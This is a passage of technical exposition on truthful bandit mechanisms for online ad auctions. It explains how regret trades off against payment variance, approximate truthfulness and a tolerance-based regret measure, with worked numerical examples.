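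This rule's regret is of order √(nT ln T) in the worst case and (n/δ) ln T when the gap is δ. The rule is deterministic, so the T^(2/3) barrier comes from missing information about payments rather than from monotonicity.

The drawback is that payments vary enormously. The theorem sets the probability of lowering an advertiser's bid to p = 1/T, where T is the number of rounds. In an auction with a million rounds, an advertiser that bids 1 and gets 100,000 clicks normally pays 100,000, its full reported value. About once in a million auctions, the auctioneer lowers the advertiser's bid and, if the advertiser still gets 100,000 clicks, pays it about 100 billion. An honest advertiser's entire profit comes from these rare payments. With two advertisers, raising p to 1/2,000 would add at most 1,000 to regret, but the auctioneer would still occasionally have to pay an advertiser about 2,000 times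 the reported value of its clicks. Christopher Wilkens and Balasubramanian Sivan later proved that no general method for making monotone rules truthful has a better worst-case trade-off between lost welfare and variable payments.

### Approximate truthfulness

An auctioneer could also shorten exploration and accept slightly wrong payments. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (2026) studies a buyer who ignores the bids for M learning rounds and then fixes the payment rule. The buyer can still adapt the allocation afterwards. The learning rounds add regret of order M, and each remaining round adds a payment error of order 1/√M. Leaving out constants, the total payment error in a million-round auction is about 32,000 with M = 1,000 and 10,000 with M = 10,000. Within this class of mechanisms, reducing regret below the explore-then-commit rate therefore weakens the incentive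 to bid honestly.

Requiring only approximate truthfulness does not always improve the regret rate. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Unknown Environments* (2025) gives an approximately truthful method whose regret bound is still of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, when the seller knows the horizon T.

### Ignoring small gaps

*A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret* (Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues, 2017) keeps the strong form of truthfulness and changes the definition of regret. The auctioneer chooses a tolerance Δ, and showing an ad adds no regret if its expected welfare is less than Δ below that of the best ad.

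If values per click are at most 1, the mechanism shows each ad 8 ln T/Δ² times for free. It then runs the same kind of auction as before, but with upper confidence bounds in place of average click rates. With high probability, the winner is within Δ of the best ad, so rounds after exploration add almost nothing to regret under the new measure, which is at most 8n ln T/Δ² + 1.

The result is consistent with the lower bound because ordinary regret can still be large. For a fixed Δ, worst-case regret grows almost in proportion to T because the mechanism does not explore long enough to separate ads with very small gaps.

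The choice of measure matters most over long horizons. With two advertisers, a billion rounds and Δ = 0.1, the mechanism with the tolerance explores for about 33,200 rounds, while the mechanism that matches the lower bound explores for 3.5 million. If the bids are 1 and 0.5 and both click rates are 0.5, the shorter exploration reduces regret from about 430,000 to 4,100. But if both bids are 1 and the click rates are 0.505 and 0.500, the mechanism with the tolerance picks the worse ad about 18 per cent of the time. Its ordinary regret is then about 900,000, compared with 8,700 for the longer exploration, but its regret under the new measure is zero.
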